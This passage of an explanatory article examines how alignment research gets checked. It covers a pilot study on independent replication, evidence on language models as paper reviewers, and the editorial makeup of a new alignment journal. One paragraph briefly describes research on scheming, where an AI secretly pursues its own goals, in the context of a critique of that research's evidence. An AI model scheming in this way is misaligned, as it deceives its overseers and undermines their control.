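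In the comments, several readers also worried about a flood of poor AI-written papers, and one suggested that authors put down a deposit large enough to pay a reviewer for rejecting their work. Someone on the journal's team liked the idea but thought it would alarm universities. Another reader asked whether the journal would accept experiments based on their design, before anyone knew the results, so that disappointing findings would still be published. The reply was that this was a low priority for a journal of mostly foundational work. The journal's published scope does include negative results, such as refutations of published papers and failed attempts to formalise an idea.

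### Does anyone check the results independently?

Peer reviewers can find errors in a paper but seldom repeat its experiments. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment needs stricter checking than most of AI because its researchers try to show that something dangerous will not happen. A model that behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests may still fail disastrously in the rest. He proposes a code of eight principles, one of which would require at least one independent, deliberately hostile replication of any major safety claim.

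Navaie registered a plan to examine at least 30 papers to find out how common such practices are. He has reported a pilot of ten, all of which he coded himself. Four were on training from human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other safety tests, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness.

| What the paper contains | Papers out of ten | 95 per cent interval for the true share |
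|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| Adequate transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| Independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0% to 28% |
| Explicit remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2% to 40% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. When a sample contains no cases, the upper end of the interval Navaie used is

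upper bound = z² / (n + z²)

where n is the number of papers and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With ten papers, this gives 27.8 per cent. Thirty papers with no cases would lower it to about 11 per cent.

Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. The pilot does make it unlikely that half of such papers cite an independent check, but it cannot distinguish a field where none do from one where a tenth do. A random sample of ten papers from the second field would contain no cases about 35 per cent of the time. The interval also assumes that the sample was random and the papers were classified correctly. Only one person classified them, and that person also wrote the proposed code, so we do not yet know how often someone else would have judged the papers differently.

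The measure also looks for verification in the paper that first reports a result, which usually appears before anyone else has had a chance to repeat the work. The emergent misalignment preprint, for instance, would probably score zero, because other groups confirmed its central finding only after it appeared. To learn how often researchers check alignment results, someone would have to follow each paper for a year or two and look for replications published elsewhere.

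Navaie reasonably calls the figures indicative and says that a larger study with a second coder is under way. Until that study appears, the pilot supports the modest claim that papers in these four areas seldom come with outside checks when published. The sample did not include theory or forum posts, so the pilot provides no evidence about them.

The new journal may not change this much. Someone on its team told a LessWrong reader that they did not yet plan to publish replications of experiments, because they wanted to start with a narrow scope. The editors do count it against a paper if its results would be hard for others to reproduce, and they want any failure to share code or data noted in the review summary.

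### Can a language model rate research?

Language models can now review a paper in minutes for about a dollar, which makes them tempting for anyone with hundreds of papers to judge. The Alignment Journal has collected the evidence on how well they do it. The largest test was at AAAI-26, an AI conference where each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score and no recommendation to accept or reject.

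In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine qualities. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2. The AI reviews were rated worse for exaggerating minor problems and making technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. Only 13.8 per cent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

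People who answered the survey may differ from those who did not, and authors may like a review because it is polite or thorough, so the organisers also ran a more objective test. They had a language model insert errors into 120 accepted papers, one error per altered copy, and counted how often a review identified the error. Their multi-stage system found substantially more errors than a single prompt did. But a planted error is easier to define than a lack of importance, so the test is best at measuring what models already do well.

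The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, has compared numerical ratings from people and models on about 33 to 45 papers. Overall ratings from the strongest models it tried, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with one another. That may be a low standard, since reviewers often disagree. The sample is also small. With 40 papers, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value from 0.1 to 0.63. Newer models may do better, but finding errors more accurately would not by itself make them good at predicting which ideas will matter.

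Respondents at AAAI also worried that authors would start writing for the AI reviewer. If ratings affect careers, an author can run the same model on twenty drafts and submit the one that scores highest. Ratings would then rise without the research improving.

A model's score can also look far more exact than the judgement behind it. In early 2026, an EA Forum user had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate the impact of a month of posts on groups including humans, animals and digital beings. The model guessed each post's potential impact, the plausibility or feasibility of its main idea, and its novelty. The final score was meant to express expected benefit per character of text, and it rises in proportion to each of these guesses.

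In the list for digital beings, the top post scored 1.34 trillion and the second scored 3,455. The top post argued that digital minds will account for nearly all future welfare, and the model put its potential impact at 10²⁰. The second post invited people to apply for mentoring in alignment theory, and the model put its potential impact at 10¹². The difference between those two guesses explains almost all of the gap in scores. The second post also appeared in the list for humans, where it scored only 28 because the model used a potential impact of 8 billion.

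These scores mainly reflect the model's estimate of how important a post's subject might be. They don't show whether anyone used the post, and a call for applicants can outscore a finished piece of research. The user who built the system recommended against relying on it alone and disagreed with some of the results. Its best feature is that readers can see and dispute the separate guesses, which they cannot do with karma.

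### Reading the work

Many people who want to reform research assessment would like evaluators to rely more on reading the work and less on metrics. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), drafted in 2012, recommends that employers and funders not use journal metrics to judge individual papers or researchers. The Leiden Manifesto of 2015 sets out ten principles for using research indicators, the first of which is that numbers should support expert judgement rather than replace it.

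Alignment employers and funders already follow part of this advice, since they rely heavily on what experts think. The new journal could move them away from it. Its founders want to make the best alignment research recognisable to outsiders, including funders, and they plan awards for outstanding papers. The journal's review summaries will help employers who read them. But employers who merely count a candidate's papers in the journal will make the mistake DORA warns against, and candidates who work on governance, benchmarks or tools will lose most.

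### Insularity, speed and expertise

When the same small community produces the research and judges it, shared assumptions can go unchallenged. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language from 50 years ago. Scientists who hoped that apes could use language tended to read too much into what the apes did. The paper argues that alignment researchers run the same risk, because a small, overlapping group who expect powerful AI soon have written most of the papers on scheming. It calls for stronger evidence of scheming because it takes the danger seriously.

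The journal has these connections too. Daniel Murfet, one of its eight senior editors, is head of research at Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, an advisory board member, is chief scientist of Resolution, which Timaeus merged with. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports alignment research, provided some of the journal's funding. But the senior editors also include Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford engineering professor who leads a team at Google DeepMind. Advisory board members can agree to hear complaints against editors.

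Speed is a good reason to share research before review but a much weaker reason to skip outside review altogether, because outsiders can review a preprint while other people are already using it. The journal's preprint rule allows this. Its team hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, though it does not expect to be that fast at first.

A mathematician from outside the field can check whether a theorem about AI agents is true, but may not know whether it matters for alignment. A specialist can judge that better, but is also more likely to share the author's assumptions. An editor can ask one reviewer of each kind, if the editor knows of suitable outsiders and they are willing.

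Reviewers are hard to find when two groups study the same thing in different words. Software that matches papers to reviewers often uses citations to work out which subjects are related, so it tends to miss people whom the author's community has never cited. The journal's developers are building a tool that uses a language model to look for similar ideas instead. It might have suggested a language-processing researcher to review an early paper on mechanistic interpretability, and that reviewer could have pointed out the earlier work on probing before publication. Some editors have responded encouragingly, but the developers do not yet know how useful the suggestions will be.
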